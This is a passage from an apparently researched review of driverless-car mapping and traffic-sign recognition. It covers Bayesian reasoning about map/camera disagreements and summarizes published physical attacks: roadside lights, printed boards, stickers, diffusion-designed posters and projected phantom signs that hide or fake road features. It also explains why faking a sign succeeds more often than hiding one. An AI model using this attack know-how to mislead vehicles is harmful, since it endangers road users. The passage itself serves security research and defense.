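The scores in different rows are not comparable, because the teams used different areas, thresholds and streets. Peng and colleagues used the standard split of nuScenes, in which many test streets also appear in the training data. Their network may have resisted false maps partly because it had already learned the real streets.

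The benefit of a coarse map also depends on distance. In Monninger and colleagues' tests, the score within an area of 60 by 30 m was 35.6 with or without the map. Over 150 by 75 m, the map raised the score from 6.1 to 9.6. The likely reason is that cameras see distant roads poorly. A false map would probably have the most influence at long range too, though the car would have time to correct the error as it came closer.

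All these errors are artificial. Peng and colleagues point out that no public benchmark pairs sensor data with maps that have actually gone out of date. They instead gave their network mirror images of the correct maps, and in the example they show, the network still drew the real road. They present this as an illustration, not proof that the network would cope with real changes.

This kind of robustness may also weaken the protection a correct map gives against altered scenes. The map and the cameras disagree both when the map is wrong and when somebody has tampered with the road, so a network that readily disregards a wrong map may also disregard a correct one. The experiments above corrupted only the maps, so they don't show how well a correct map would protect a car when its cameras record an altered scene.

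### Detecting that the road has changed

A car can also use a live drawing of the road to check its stored map. Du and colleagues' software compares the two and labels each element as matched if it appears in both, outdated if it appears only in the stored map, or newly observed if it appears only in the live drawing.

As with signs, a mismatch alone doesn't show whether roadworks, a blocked view, a position error or an attacker caused it. Judging the cause therefore depends heavily on how likely a real change is at any one spot, which the next section covers.

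There is little evidence on how well change detection works on real roads. The best-known dataset comes from *Trust, but Verify* (2022), by Lambert and Hays. Sun, Yang and colleagues considered using it in *Mind the map!* (2023) but found that it labels only whether the map fits the sensor data and doesn't supply the corrected map. They also found that its real changes are few and reserved for validation and testing, so the training examples are synthetic. Any accuracy figure from this dataset therefore rests on a small number of real changes.

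Later researchers have made more artificial examples of outdated maps. *SceneEdited* (2025) starts with up-to-date three-dimensional city scenes and creates outdated versions by removing objects or inserting them from a library of more than 1,000. Every change therefore has an exact label. But deleting a pole from a scan is a simpler change than roadworks, which can involve cones, half-erased paint and temporary signs.

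Combining reports from many cars should make detection more reliable. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) describes the usual steps as collecting data, extracting features, detecting changes and merging the results into the map, and notes that noise, sparse observations and uneven sensor quality complicate every step. Its simulation relates fleet size to the accuracy of a traffic-sign map. But Lou and colleagues warn that a false map produced by one car could enter the shared map and mislead every car that uses it. Automatic updating therefore gives an attacker a way to affect cars that never pass the altered scene.

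### The prior that remains without a map

A network with no stored map still has a learned prior. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its drawings match the examples, so the weights reflect which roads were common in them. When the cameras provide little information, the network tends to draw what usually appeared in similar images.

Some of this is memory of particular streets. MapTRv2, a widely used network without a map input, scores 61.3 on the standard split of nuScenes, according to Peng and colleagues. Shon and colleagues list its score as 29.9 when the test streets are in different places from the training streets. Some of the new test streets may be harder, but a drop of more than half suggests that training had unintentionally stored a rough map of Boston and Singapore in the network's weights.

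Networks also learn which layouts are typical. Lou and colleagues studied this with symmetric and asymmetric road scenes. In a symmetric scene, the left and right edges have similar or mirrored shapes, as on a straight road. In an asymmetric scene, one edge turns away while the other stays fairly straight, as at a fork or a merge. They took 100 scenes of each kind from nuScenes and checked whether two networks, MapTR and VectorMapNet, drew each scene as the right kind.

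None of the scenes had been tampered with. VectorMapNet drew 60 of the 100 asymmetric scenes as symmetric but made the opposite mistake in only 7. For MapTR, the numbers were 31 and 19 in the paper's table (the text gives 35 instead of 31). The bias toward symmetry is therefore strong in VectorMapNet and much weaker in MapTR, where the difference could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

Lou and colleagues trace the bias partly to the training data, in which only about a fifth to a quarter of the scenes were asymmetric. The decoder also contributes, because its query for one road edge takes in information from the others. If the cameras can't see where the right edge turns off, the network may draw it straight to match the left edge. Its measured uncertainty was also lower when it made this mistake, averaging 0.178 for asymmetric scenes that it drew as symmetric, compared with 0.464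 when it drew an asymmetric road. A system that gives more weight to the more confident source, as *ReSMap* does with its camera and satellite branches, might therefore favor the camera-based prediction when it is wrong.

### Light and patterns at the roadside

Lou and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could trigger the bias deliberately. They simulated a bright flashlight or a 3 by 2 m printed board beside the road in 100 asymmetric scenes. One attack aimed to make a turn disappear from the drawn map, and the other aimed to make the road edge turn too early. A standard path-planning program then planned routes from the maps MapTR drew.

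Without interference, the planner failed to reach at least one of its goals in 27% of scenes. The attack that removed turns raised this to 44%, whether it used the light or the board. Planned paths crossed a real road edge in 10% of scenes without interference. Attacks that moved the turn raised this to 27% with the light and 21% with the board.

The symmetry bias explains only part of this damage. Some of it comes from shining a bright light into a camera, which would disturb almost any vision system. When the team tried random roadside positions for the light, without using the bias, and kept the one that worked best, the rate of unsafe paths rose from 10% to 22%. Using the bias to choose the position added another 5 percentage points. For unreachable goals, using the bias accounted for 10 points of the 17-point increase.

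Lidar reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Under the light, the GeMap network left goals unreachable in 36% of scenes when it used cameras alone, and in 27% when it also used lidar. VAD is a single network that both draws the map and plans the path. Its map score fell from 50.8 to 22.2 under the light, and the average error of its planned path over the next three seconds grew from 0.77 m to 3.71 m.

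The team repeated the attacks with a test car on closed roads in an industrial park. Without interference, MapTR drew the correct layout in seven of eight asymmetric scenes. The attack to remove the turn succeeded in all eight with the light and in seven with the board, although one of the eight scenes was already wrong without an attack. The attack to move the turn succeeded in only three scenes with the light and two with the board. At night the board stopped working because it was barely visible to the cameras. The researchers used the car to collect images and examined the maps that MapTR drew from them. The figures for blocked routes and unsafe paths come from the dataset, so nobody has shown this attack making a car leave the road.

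In one test, a passing vehicle briefly blocked the view of the turn, and MapTR drew a straight road even without the light. This is perhaps the clearest sign that the network was using a learned prior to fill in what the cameras could not see. It also means that ordinary traffic can cause the same error as an attack.

Context can help a network resist an attack as well as mislead it. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found that attacks on a single point often failed because the network recovered the correct layout from another visible road edge that still showed the curve. Disturbing a second edge as well raised the share of scenes with unreachable goals from 42% to 53%, averaged over three networks. The attacks used near-infrared light, which many cameras detect but people barely notice.

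Natural-looking changes to a road can have similar effects. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used an image-generating network to add features such as shadows and wet surfaces to nuScenes scenes while keeping the road layout the same. The altered images suppressed 57.7% of MapTR's road-edge detections, and others made it draw edges that didn't exist. Finding these images required full access to MapTR's internals, and most of the tests were digital. In a small trial on a closed road, rough chalk copies of the patterns shifted MapTR's output in the intended direction. The team also found the same failures in unaltered footage, so some roads can cause them without an attacker.

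Without a stored map, the car therefore relies on the expectations in a network's weights. These are wrong where the road is unusual, even if it has been that way for decades, whereas a surveyed map is wrong where the road has changed since the survey. A current HD map would record a fork that MapTR tends to straighten, and software could compare the map with MapTR's output. But Lou and colleagues say that the planning stage of commercial systems rarely checks its map input rigorously.

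Stored maps are also easier to correct than learned priors. A mapping team can find one junction in a stored map and fix it, whereas Lou and colleagues had to train MapTR further on 2,471 asymmetric scenes. This training reduced the share of scenes with unreachable goals from 44% to 33% under the light, but only from 44% to 41% under the printed board. Both figures were still above the original network's 27% without an attack.

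## What probability says about checking a sign against a map

When a car's camera and map disagree about a stop sign, how much to trust each one depends on how often signs are added or removed, and how often the camera software misses real signs or detects ones that aren't there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, combines these rates. A mapped sign that the camera misses is a very different problem from a detected sign that isn't on the map.

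### Bayes' rule in odds form

If something has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. For a sign, Bayes' rule is

odds after the camera's report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a given report if the sign is there, divided by the probability of the same report if it isn't. The map gives the odds that the sign is there before the report.

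Roboticists use the same calculation to keep maps current. *Visual Localization and Mapping in Dynamic and Changing Environments* (2022) starts each newly mapped object at a 50% probability of being there and updates that probability after every observation. *Perpetua* (2025) describes a related method, the persistence filter, which also models how long objects usually last before they disappear. The filter needs two sensor error rates, the probability of missing an object that is there and the probability of reporting one that isn't.

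The numbers in these examples are invented. A mapped stop sign is still there with probability 0.999, and an unmapped spot has a new, genuine stop sign with probability 0.001. The camera software detects 98% of real signs. Where a mapped sign is gone, the software still reports one 1% of the time. At unmapped spots with no sign, it reports one 0.01% of the time. The false-alarm rates differ because the software may accept weaker evidence of a sign where the map shows one.

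| Map | Camera | Odds before the report | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the sign is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Sign | 999 to 1 | 0.98/0.01 = 98 | 0.99999 |
| Sign | No sign | 999 to 1 | 0.02/0.99 ≈ 0.02 | 0.95 |
| No sign | Sign | 1 to 999 | 0.98/0.0001 = 9,800 | 0.91 |
| No sign | No sign | 1 to 999 | 0.02/0.9999 ≈ 0.02 | 0.00002 |

### A mapped sign that the camera misses

A hypothetical map lists a million stop signs. Crews have removed 1,000 of them, and the camera software correctly reports 990 of these as absent. It also misses 2% of the 999,000 signs that remain, which is 19,980. About 95% of the "no sign" reports are wrong because camera misses are about 20 times as common as removals.

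Whether the car should stop also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If running a real stop sign is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability that the sign is real is above 1/101, or about 1%, so it should clearly stop at 0.95.

Hiding a sign therefore gains an attacker little, because the car already has good reason to doubt the camera when it finds no sign where the map records one. Including such attacks in the calculation strengthens this conclusion. If vandals hid one sign in ten, the camera's overall miss rate would rise to about 12%, and the probability that an unseen mapped sign was still there would rise from 0.95 to 0.99. But this protects the car only if its map records the sign and its software acts on the map when the camera finds nothing.

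### A sign that the map lacks

Suppose a thousand of a million unmapped spots have a new, genuine stop sign, and the camera detects 980 of them. The other 999,000 spots produce about 100 false alarms. Of the 1,080 reported signs, 91% are genuine, so the car should obey a reported sign.

A camera is as likely to detect a convincing fake as a genuine sign, so the likelihood ratio between "new sign" and "good fake" is 1, and a detection doesn't change the odds between them. Those odds depend only on how common each is, and fakes are presumably rare. If one unmapped spot in 100,000 had a fake, an unexpected sign would still be genuine with probability 0.90, so a car that correctly applies these averages would obey the fake.

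A stricter filter doesn't solve this. If the car ignored unmapped signs that were less than 95% likely to be genuine, it would reject all 1,080 reports. That would avoid the false alarms and defeat the fake sign, but the car would drive past 980 genuine stop signs.

To tell a false sign from a real one, the software needs evidence that differs between them. Lidar's shape measurements and records of how people drive can expose some false signs, but not a good replica on a real pole, because it has the right shape and drivers stop for it too.

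The map can still help by showing what kind of road the car is on. A new stop sign is far less likely on a fast through road than on a residential street. If the prior probability of a new sign on the through road were one in a million, a camera report would raise it to only about 1%. Ignoring the sign could then be reasonable, especially since a sudden stop is more dangerous on a fast road. A fake sign is therefore more likely to work where a real one could plausibly appear.

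### Instructions that no map holds

A government could require road authorities to register every sign before putting it up, and let driverless cars ignore the rest. This might work for permanent signs, but *Trust, but Verify* notes that temporary changes, such as construction and road blockades, are far more common in cities than permanent ones. The paper leaves temporary lanes and closures to the car's own object detection. *Diff-Net* (2021), a paper on detecting map changes, gives a portable traffic signal that has just moved as an example of a map error. Some instructions last only seconds, as when a crossing guard raises a stop sign, a school bus extends its stop arm or a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

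The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), an international treaty signed in Vienna, requires road users to obey signs, signals and markings even when these appear to contradict other traffic rules. Road users must also promptly obey officials directing traffic, whose instructions take precedence over all three.

American state laws are similar. The Texas Transportation Code's *Traffic Signs, Signals, and Markings* chapter requires drivers to obey official signs and signals unless a police officer, traffic officer or escort flagger (someone who directs traffic around oversize loads) directs otherwise. The code's *General Provisions* chapter forbids drivers to willfully disobey lawful directions from police officers, escort flaggers or school crossing guards on duty. Another section requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals.

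The law contains something like a prior for unexpected signs. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Traffic Signs, Signals and Markings*, a sign whose position roughly conforms to the law is presumed official until competent evidence shows otherwise. A Hawaii court relied on this presumption in 1992 to treat a stop sign as authorized. California has the same rule, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2026). Drivers can't check whether a sign was authorized, so by law they should assume it is real. Texas bans signs that imitate official ones and lets the road authority remove them without notice, but this helps only after someone has spotted the fake.

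Hawaii and Texas don't enforce a rule that depends on a sign if an ordinarily observant person couldn't have seen and read the sign. A driver who passes a stop sign hidden behind a branch may therefore escape a fine, but a car with a good map should still stop, because the map makes it likely that the sign is there. The legal exception probably doesn't cover a sticker that confuses only a camera, since a person could still read the sign.

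Regulators are now applying these duties to driverless cars. In April 2026 California adopted rules that let police cite companies for their cars' moving violations, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Officers could issue notices from July 1, and manufacturers have 72 hours to respond, according to the technology-law blog Inside Global Tech. In June a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under a British proposal for guidance on such systems, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), they must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents". These instructions may come as lights, sirens, audio messages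 or written signs.

California's rules also let local emergency officials issue electronic geofencing directives, which mark out an area digitally. A car could receive a directive before its cameras detect the emergency, and an attacker couldn't forge one just by printing a fake sign. But crossing guards will probably still direct traffic by hand, so cars will still have to obey some instructions that they can only see.

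### Altered signs

An altering attack combines a hidden sign with an unexpected one. When stickers make the software read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, the software misses a sign that is on the map and detects one that isn't. The earlier calculations would give a 95% chance that the stop sign is still there and a 91% chance that the speed limit sign is genuine. Both conclusions could be true if the junction has two signs, but not if they refer to the same metal plate.

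The car therefore has to compare two complete explanations. Either the stop sign is still there and the software misread it, or the city replaced it with a speed limit sign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a swap has happened at one stop sign in 100,000, and that the software spontaneously misreads one stop sign in 10,000 as a speed limit sign. The odds in favor of the stop sign are then about

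(0.99999 × 0.0001) / (0.00001 × 0.98) ≈ 10 to 1

or a probability of 0.91. The stop sign is the better explanation because cities rarely make this particular swap. So a map protects well against this alteration, as it does against hiding a stop sign.

The map gives speed limits less protection because cities do change them. If one limit in 1,000 had changed since the survey and the car read a limit that differed from the map, the same misreading rate would give only a 9% chance that the old limit still applied. A sign that an attacker has altered from one plausible limit to another is therefore trusted about as much as a convincing new sign.

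### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that errors are independent and nobody chooses where they occur, that the car knows where it is, and that the map is reasonably current. An attacker can make most of these assumptions false.

Whether reports are independent matters most when the camera doesn't detect a mapped sign. After one "no sign" report, the probability that the sign is still there is 0.95. If the software treats further reports as independent evidence, the probability falls to 0.29 after the second and below 0.01 after the third. At 20 images per second, a car could dismiss a mapped stop sign in a fraction of a second. But a sticker that hides the sign from the camera in one image will probably hide it in the next, so a sequence of similar images may contain little more evidence than one. Unless the software allows for this, a hiding attack can overcome even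 a strong map prior.

Natural causes produce the same error. *Better Together* (2020) explains that when something blocks the view or a sensor degrades, a filter may treat many missed detections as evidence that the objects have disappeared. It proposes discarding a round of observations if the sensors detect too few of the objects that should be visible together. This should help when a truck blocks part of the street, but it would help less with a sticker on one sign, because the sensors would still detect everything around the sign.

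Waiting for another drive makes the evidence more independent, at least when the errors come from passing trucks or bad light. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a review, warns that one vehicle's biased view can produce false reports of map changes. But a sticker stays in place between drives, so it can cause the same error again. The persistence filter adds another risk because, according to *Perpetua*, it treats a vanished object as permanently gone. It might therefore not restore a sign hidden by stickers after somebody cleans them off.

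Even a small chance that the car has its position wrong makes the map weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the car has looked up the wrong stretch of road and that its real location has no stop sign. The probability in the missing-sign example then falls from 0.95 to about 0.65. The car should still stop, but an attacker who could shift its estimated position without the software detecting it could make the map's record irrelevant.

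Only a few of the assumptions have published measurements, and one of them is how current maps are. *Trust, but Verify* divided the maps of six American cities into squares 30 meters across and counted changes to lanes and crosswalks over five months. The share of squares that changed ranged from 0.07% in Palo Alto to 0.68% in Pittsburgh. The chance that a car would encounter a changed square at any given time was much lower, about 5.5 in 100,000. These figures don't cover signs, but they give a range of values for testing the examples.

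With a rate of change like Pittsburgh's and no map updates for five months, there would be a 75% chance that the missing sign was still there. With the lower encounter rate as the prior, there would be a 35% chance that the unexpected sign was genuine. Both are far above the 1% at which stopping becomes the better choice under the assumed losses, so the decisions in the two examples don't depend on the exact rate of change.

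The false-alarm rate matters more. *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021) reports a system that detected changes in traffic signs with an accuracy above 85%. If that meant 15% misses and 15% false alarms, the probability that an unexpected sign was genuine would be only about 0.006, and the car should ignore it. The system was meant to update maps, not to decide when to brake, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Still, the example shows that obeying unexpected signs makes sense only if false alarms are very rare, so the rates measured in trials of real defenses are important.

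The probabilities are averages over many places, but an attacker can choose where to put a fake sign. Better use of context can even help the attacker. Near roadworks, the prior for a new sign might reasonably be 0.1 instead of 0.001, which would raise the probability the car assigns to a fake sign being real from 0.91 to more than 0.99. An attacker can also choose a place where the map is old, the camera's view is poor, or a needless stop would do the most harm.

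### Rules for disagreement

A designer has to turn these probabilities into a rule. Suppose a fleet passes a million mapped stop signs and a million unmapped spots, with the same invented rates and no attacks. Three simple rules would have these results:

| Rule | Genuine signs run | Needless stops | If an attacker hides a mapped sign | If an attacker adds a false stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
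| Trust the map | 1,000 | 1,000 | Car stops | Car drives on |
| Trust the camera | 20,000 | 110 | Car runs the sign | Car stops needlessly |
| Stop if either reports a sign | 20 | 1,100 | Car stops | Car stops needlessly |

A car that trusted the map would also ignore every crossing guard. Under the cautious rule, the car runs the fewest stop signs but makes more needless stops. Real streets have far more spots without a sign than with one, so the number of false alarms would be higher than in the table.

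For speed limits, the cautious rule means obeying the lower of the sign's limit and the map's. Making a 25 mph sign look like 65 mph then gains an attacker nothing as long as the map still lists 25, but an attacker can slow the car by adding a false 25 mph sign to a fast road. In general, the cautious rule limits speeding and running signs but lets an attacker stop or slow the car almost at will.

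That weakness also exists without any signs. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for ordinary objects that could make planning software needlessly give up a maneuver. They tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware and found nine flaws. Seven could cause a permanent stop, one could cause an emergency stop, and one could keep the car from reaching its destination in some other way. In simulations and tests with recorded sensor data, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles entirely off the road made a car stop on an empty street. The software detected the objects correctly, but its safety margins were too cautious.

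Such stops can be dangerous. Wan and colleagues give the examples of emergency braking on a highway exit ramp and a stalled car that forces others into the oncoming lane. They add that an attacker could cause a stop outside a fire station. A needless stop does little harm on a quiet street but perhaps more on a highway, so a sensible rule would depend on the road and the traffic behind the car. If there is time, slowing down first lets the sensors collect more evidence before the car stops completely.

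The car can also ask remote staff, who can recognize a crossing guard or a strange sticker that the software can't interpret, but they make mistakes too. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on January 12. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody crashed, and five human drivers also passed the bus. In November, the car safety regulator NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over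 School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Remote help also fails when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. The requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The outage also hit cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of robotaxis freezing when they lose contact with remote staff. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who handle each car separately may struggle to clear the jam.

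An attacker who caused disagreements at many junctions could in principle create a similar backlog. Waymo responded to the outage by sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In Bayes' rule, this information changes the prior odds. During a known power cut, a signal that appears dark probably is dark, so the car has less reason to wait for a person to confirm it.

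## Tests of altered signs on production cars

The preceding examples used invented error rates. Researchers have measured some real rates by driving ordinary cars past signs designed to mislead them. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers could only watch what each car displayed or did. Most of the tests took place in parking lots or on closed tracks.

### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

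Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Their paper lists five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), four of which they tested. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they identify the tested cars only as C1 to C4. C1 displays stop signs, C3 and C4 display speed limits, and C2 displays both.

Wang's team concentrated on hiding attacks and chose three published ones that had already worked on detectors other than those they were designed for. One came from Eykholt's team and the others from Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). None of the three teams had released code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On research detectors, the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better.

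Wang and colleagues designed the patterns using two popular research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates for the cars' secret software. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations.

The team ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They set up stop signs and 25 mph signs and drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, the structure's speed limit. When its signs had no stickers, every car recognized them in all three runs.

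Papers on these attacks usually report detector-level success, the share of camera images in which the detector gives the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues instead measured system-level success, counting an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. A stop sign has to appear before the car reaches it. In the three cars that read speed limits, a new limit appears only as the car passes the sign, since it doesn't apply until then.

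Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. Both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, one using Eykholt's attack and the other Zhao's. Jia's attack failed on every car, although it had fooled an unidentified production car in its own paper. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% on unfamiliar detectors. Comparing the two rates makes the cars look somewhat more resistant than they are, because the 51.6% was measured on detectors, while the 6.67% counts whole approaches to a sign.

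Three runs are also very few, since a pattern that worked on half of all approaches would still fail all three one time in eight. Wang and colleagues reply that each approach gives the car many chances to detect the sign, so the result of a run is less random than it looks. They add that 30 runs per sign would take at least 10 hours for each car, and the lighting would change in that time.

They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They reached this figure by adding up all sales of the five listed brands, including the one they did not test, and assuming that every model of a brand has the same sign reader. The true share could well be lower.

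### A sign kept for a minute

To find out why so few attacks worked, the team tested how long the cars kept a sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where the sign had been. If the car still had the sign in memory, a speed limit would appear on the display at that point, or a stop sign already on the display would disappear.

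C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in every run, even when they had seen it for only one second. C1 no longer had it after 20 seconds, the shortest interval tested. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one image to the next, typically keeps an object for less than 3 seconds after the last detection. Wang and colleagues call the longer-lasting memory spatial memorization because it ends when the car reaches a certain place, not after a set time.

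This is memory within a single trip, not an HD map. The signs could not have come from a map, because the team had put them on the roof temporarily. The cars still displayed the unaltered signs, so none of the cars needed a map to confirm a sign, at least where the map had no sign to compare it with.

### From single images to a whole approach

Memory changes how hard each attack is. Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect a sign on its approach, and an attack succeeds at each chance with probability x, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, because one correct detection puts the sign in memory. Its chance of success is

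x · x · … · x = xᵐ

An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. It fails at each chance with probability 1 − x and at all of them with probability (1 − x)ᵐ, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five chances, the two attacks compare as follows:

| Success at each chance | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% |

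An attack that works half the time therefore almost always produces a false sign but almost never hides a real one. For any x, the appearing attack is at least as likely to succeed as the hiding attack, because xᵐ is at most x and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ is at least x. Defensive software can defeat a hiding attack by restoring the correct reading at a single moment, but it has to work at every moment to defeat an appearing attack.

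The number of chances depends on the distance d over which the car can detect the sign, its speed v, and the time t it needs to store a detection:

m = d / (v·t)

Nobody outside the companies knows t. The memory test shows only that one second is enough. For a car that detects a sign over the last 30 m at 25 mph, m is about 2.7 if t is one second and about 54 if t is a twentieth of a second. A hiding attack with x = 0.9 would succeed 75% of the time in the first case and 0.4% in the second. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over 20 values of t and three speeds, but the average hides how widely the results vary.

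The formulas also assume that the chances are independent, but results from successive images of the same sticker are not independent. If a sticker either worked for the whole approach or not at all, both kinds of attack would succeed with probability x, and memory would make no difference. Real success rates probably fall between x and the figures in the table.

The car in the rooftop test also moved very slowly, which makes a sign harder to hide. If a car can detect a sign from 50 m and needs a second to store it, it has about 22 chances to do so at 5 mph but only four or five at 25 mph. With x = 0.9, a hiding attack would succeed about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph. Some of the patterns that failed on the roof might therefore work at street speeds.

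### Recalculated success rates

Wang and colleagues used the model to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks. They printed the altered stop signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 m away and ran the images through research detectors. Because an attack's success varies with distance, they multiplied together the rates for successive 5 m stretches instead of using a single value of x.

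| Hiding attack | Detector it was made for: single images | Detector it was made for: system level | Six other detectors: single images | Six other detectors: system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The large drops occur because the attacks rarely work at some distances. Eykholt's pattern hid the sign in practically every image taken from beyond 20 m but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 m, where the detector would usually detect it again. Oddly, two of the attacks do better at system level on detectors they were not made for than on those they were, probably because the results are averaged and a detector that a pattern fools at every distance raises the average a great deal.

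These system-level figures are based on what the dashboard displayed and don't show whether the car could stop in time. An attack counts as failed even if the stop sign first appears on the dashboard when the car is 10 m away from it. At 25 mph, a car covers that distance in 0.9 seconds, which is too little time for a normal stop.

Zhao's paper also included an appearing attack. On the detector both attacks were made for, the hiding attack worked in about three times as many images as the appearing attack, but with memory included, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On detectors they were not made for, the appearing attack succeeded 64.2% of the time and the hiding attack 12.4%. Zhao's team also developed a more elaborate pattern to make false signs work over a longer range. When Wang and colleagues added it to Eykholt's attack, success in single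 images rose by 22%, but success at system level rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

### What memory does not explain

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason so few attacks worked on real cars. A car-by-car comparison of their two experiments only weakly supports this explanation.

| Car and sign | Attacks that worked | Sign in memory after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | no |
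| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

The only car fooled by any attack had long-term memory, while C1 resisted every attack without it. If memory were the main protection, the stop-sign results should be reversed, so memory alone cannot explain the low success rate. C1 may have had a shorter memory that the test missed, because the team tested no interval under 20 seconds. The scoring may also have favored C1, if an attack counted as a failure whenever the car displayed the sign even briefly before reaching it.

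A simpler explanation is that most of the patterns did not fool the cars' detectors. The patterns were made for YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and the cars may use quite different detectors. Testing which explanation is right would require the detector's output for each image, which production cars don't provide. Wang and colleagues also can't say why C2's stop-sign reader was easier to fool than some research detectors. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or may be slow to adopt newer networks.

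The recalculated rates provide some indirect support. Across all three attacks, the average rate for unfamiliar detectors fell from 39.1% to 12.6% once the model included memory. The rate on real stop-sign readers was 2 in 12, or about 17%. That is close to 12.6%, but it comes from only two cars, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

Memory gives a car no protection against a pattern that hides a sign from every distance. At 5 mph, a pattern must work almost continuously to hide a sign from a car with memory. If the car has 22 independent chances to detect the sign, the pattern would have to succeed about 97% of the time at each one to hide the sign on even half of the approaches. Each of the two patterns hid the sign from C2 in all three trials.

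### False signs

If the model is right, attacks that add false signs should work much better on production cars than attacks that hide real ones. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two cars from leading brands. They used an image-generating network to design 60 cm square posters that resemble graffiti or advertising but that a detector classifies as a sign. The posters were meant to make one car detect a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a "Children Crossing" sign.

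The team drove past each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of passes. Between passes they drove away and made sure the car's memory was clear, so that one success could not be counted several times.

The contrast with 6.67% fits the model, but the two studies used different attacks, signs and cars, so memory may not be the cause. Ma and colleagues also argue that their stop-sign poster would always work at system level, even at night, though they didn't test a production car at night. The poster fooled a research detector in only 47.8% of night images, but with five independent attempts, the formula gives a 96% chance of success.

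The posters were imperfect disguises. Of 121 people shown pictures of them, 21% thought the posters showed a real sign of the type in question, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

A car also has to detect a false sign early enough for it to affect the driving. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, the car stopped for their poster in all ten trials but never for three earlier designs, including Zhao's. The car detected Zhao's pattern only at short range, too late to react. A single detection may be enough to show a sign on the dashboard, but not necessarily to make the car brake.

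In older tests, driver-assistance systems reacted to false signs shown for less than half a second. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Phantom of the ADAS*, inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. Their project page says the sign appeared for 125 milliseconds. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarizes a Wired article, the Tesla needed 0.42 seconds and a Mobileye unit 0.125, or about eight images and two or three images at 20 images per second. A car may therefore accept a sign in well under the one-second limit from the memory test, though the tests used different systems.

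The Mobileye unit, the 630, is a windshield camera with a small display that owners can add to a car. It warns the driver but doesn't steer or brake. *MobilBye* (2019) describes an attack that uses a projector on a drone to show the unit false traffic signs. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), Nassi, Shams and colleagues examined what the 630 PRO version recognizes as a sign. They projected signs in the wrong colors onto a screen and drove toward them at about 25 km/h, and the unit recognized all of them. It also recognized a sign projected onto the leaves of a tree.

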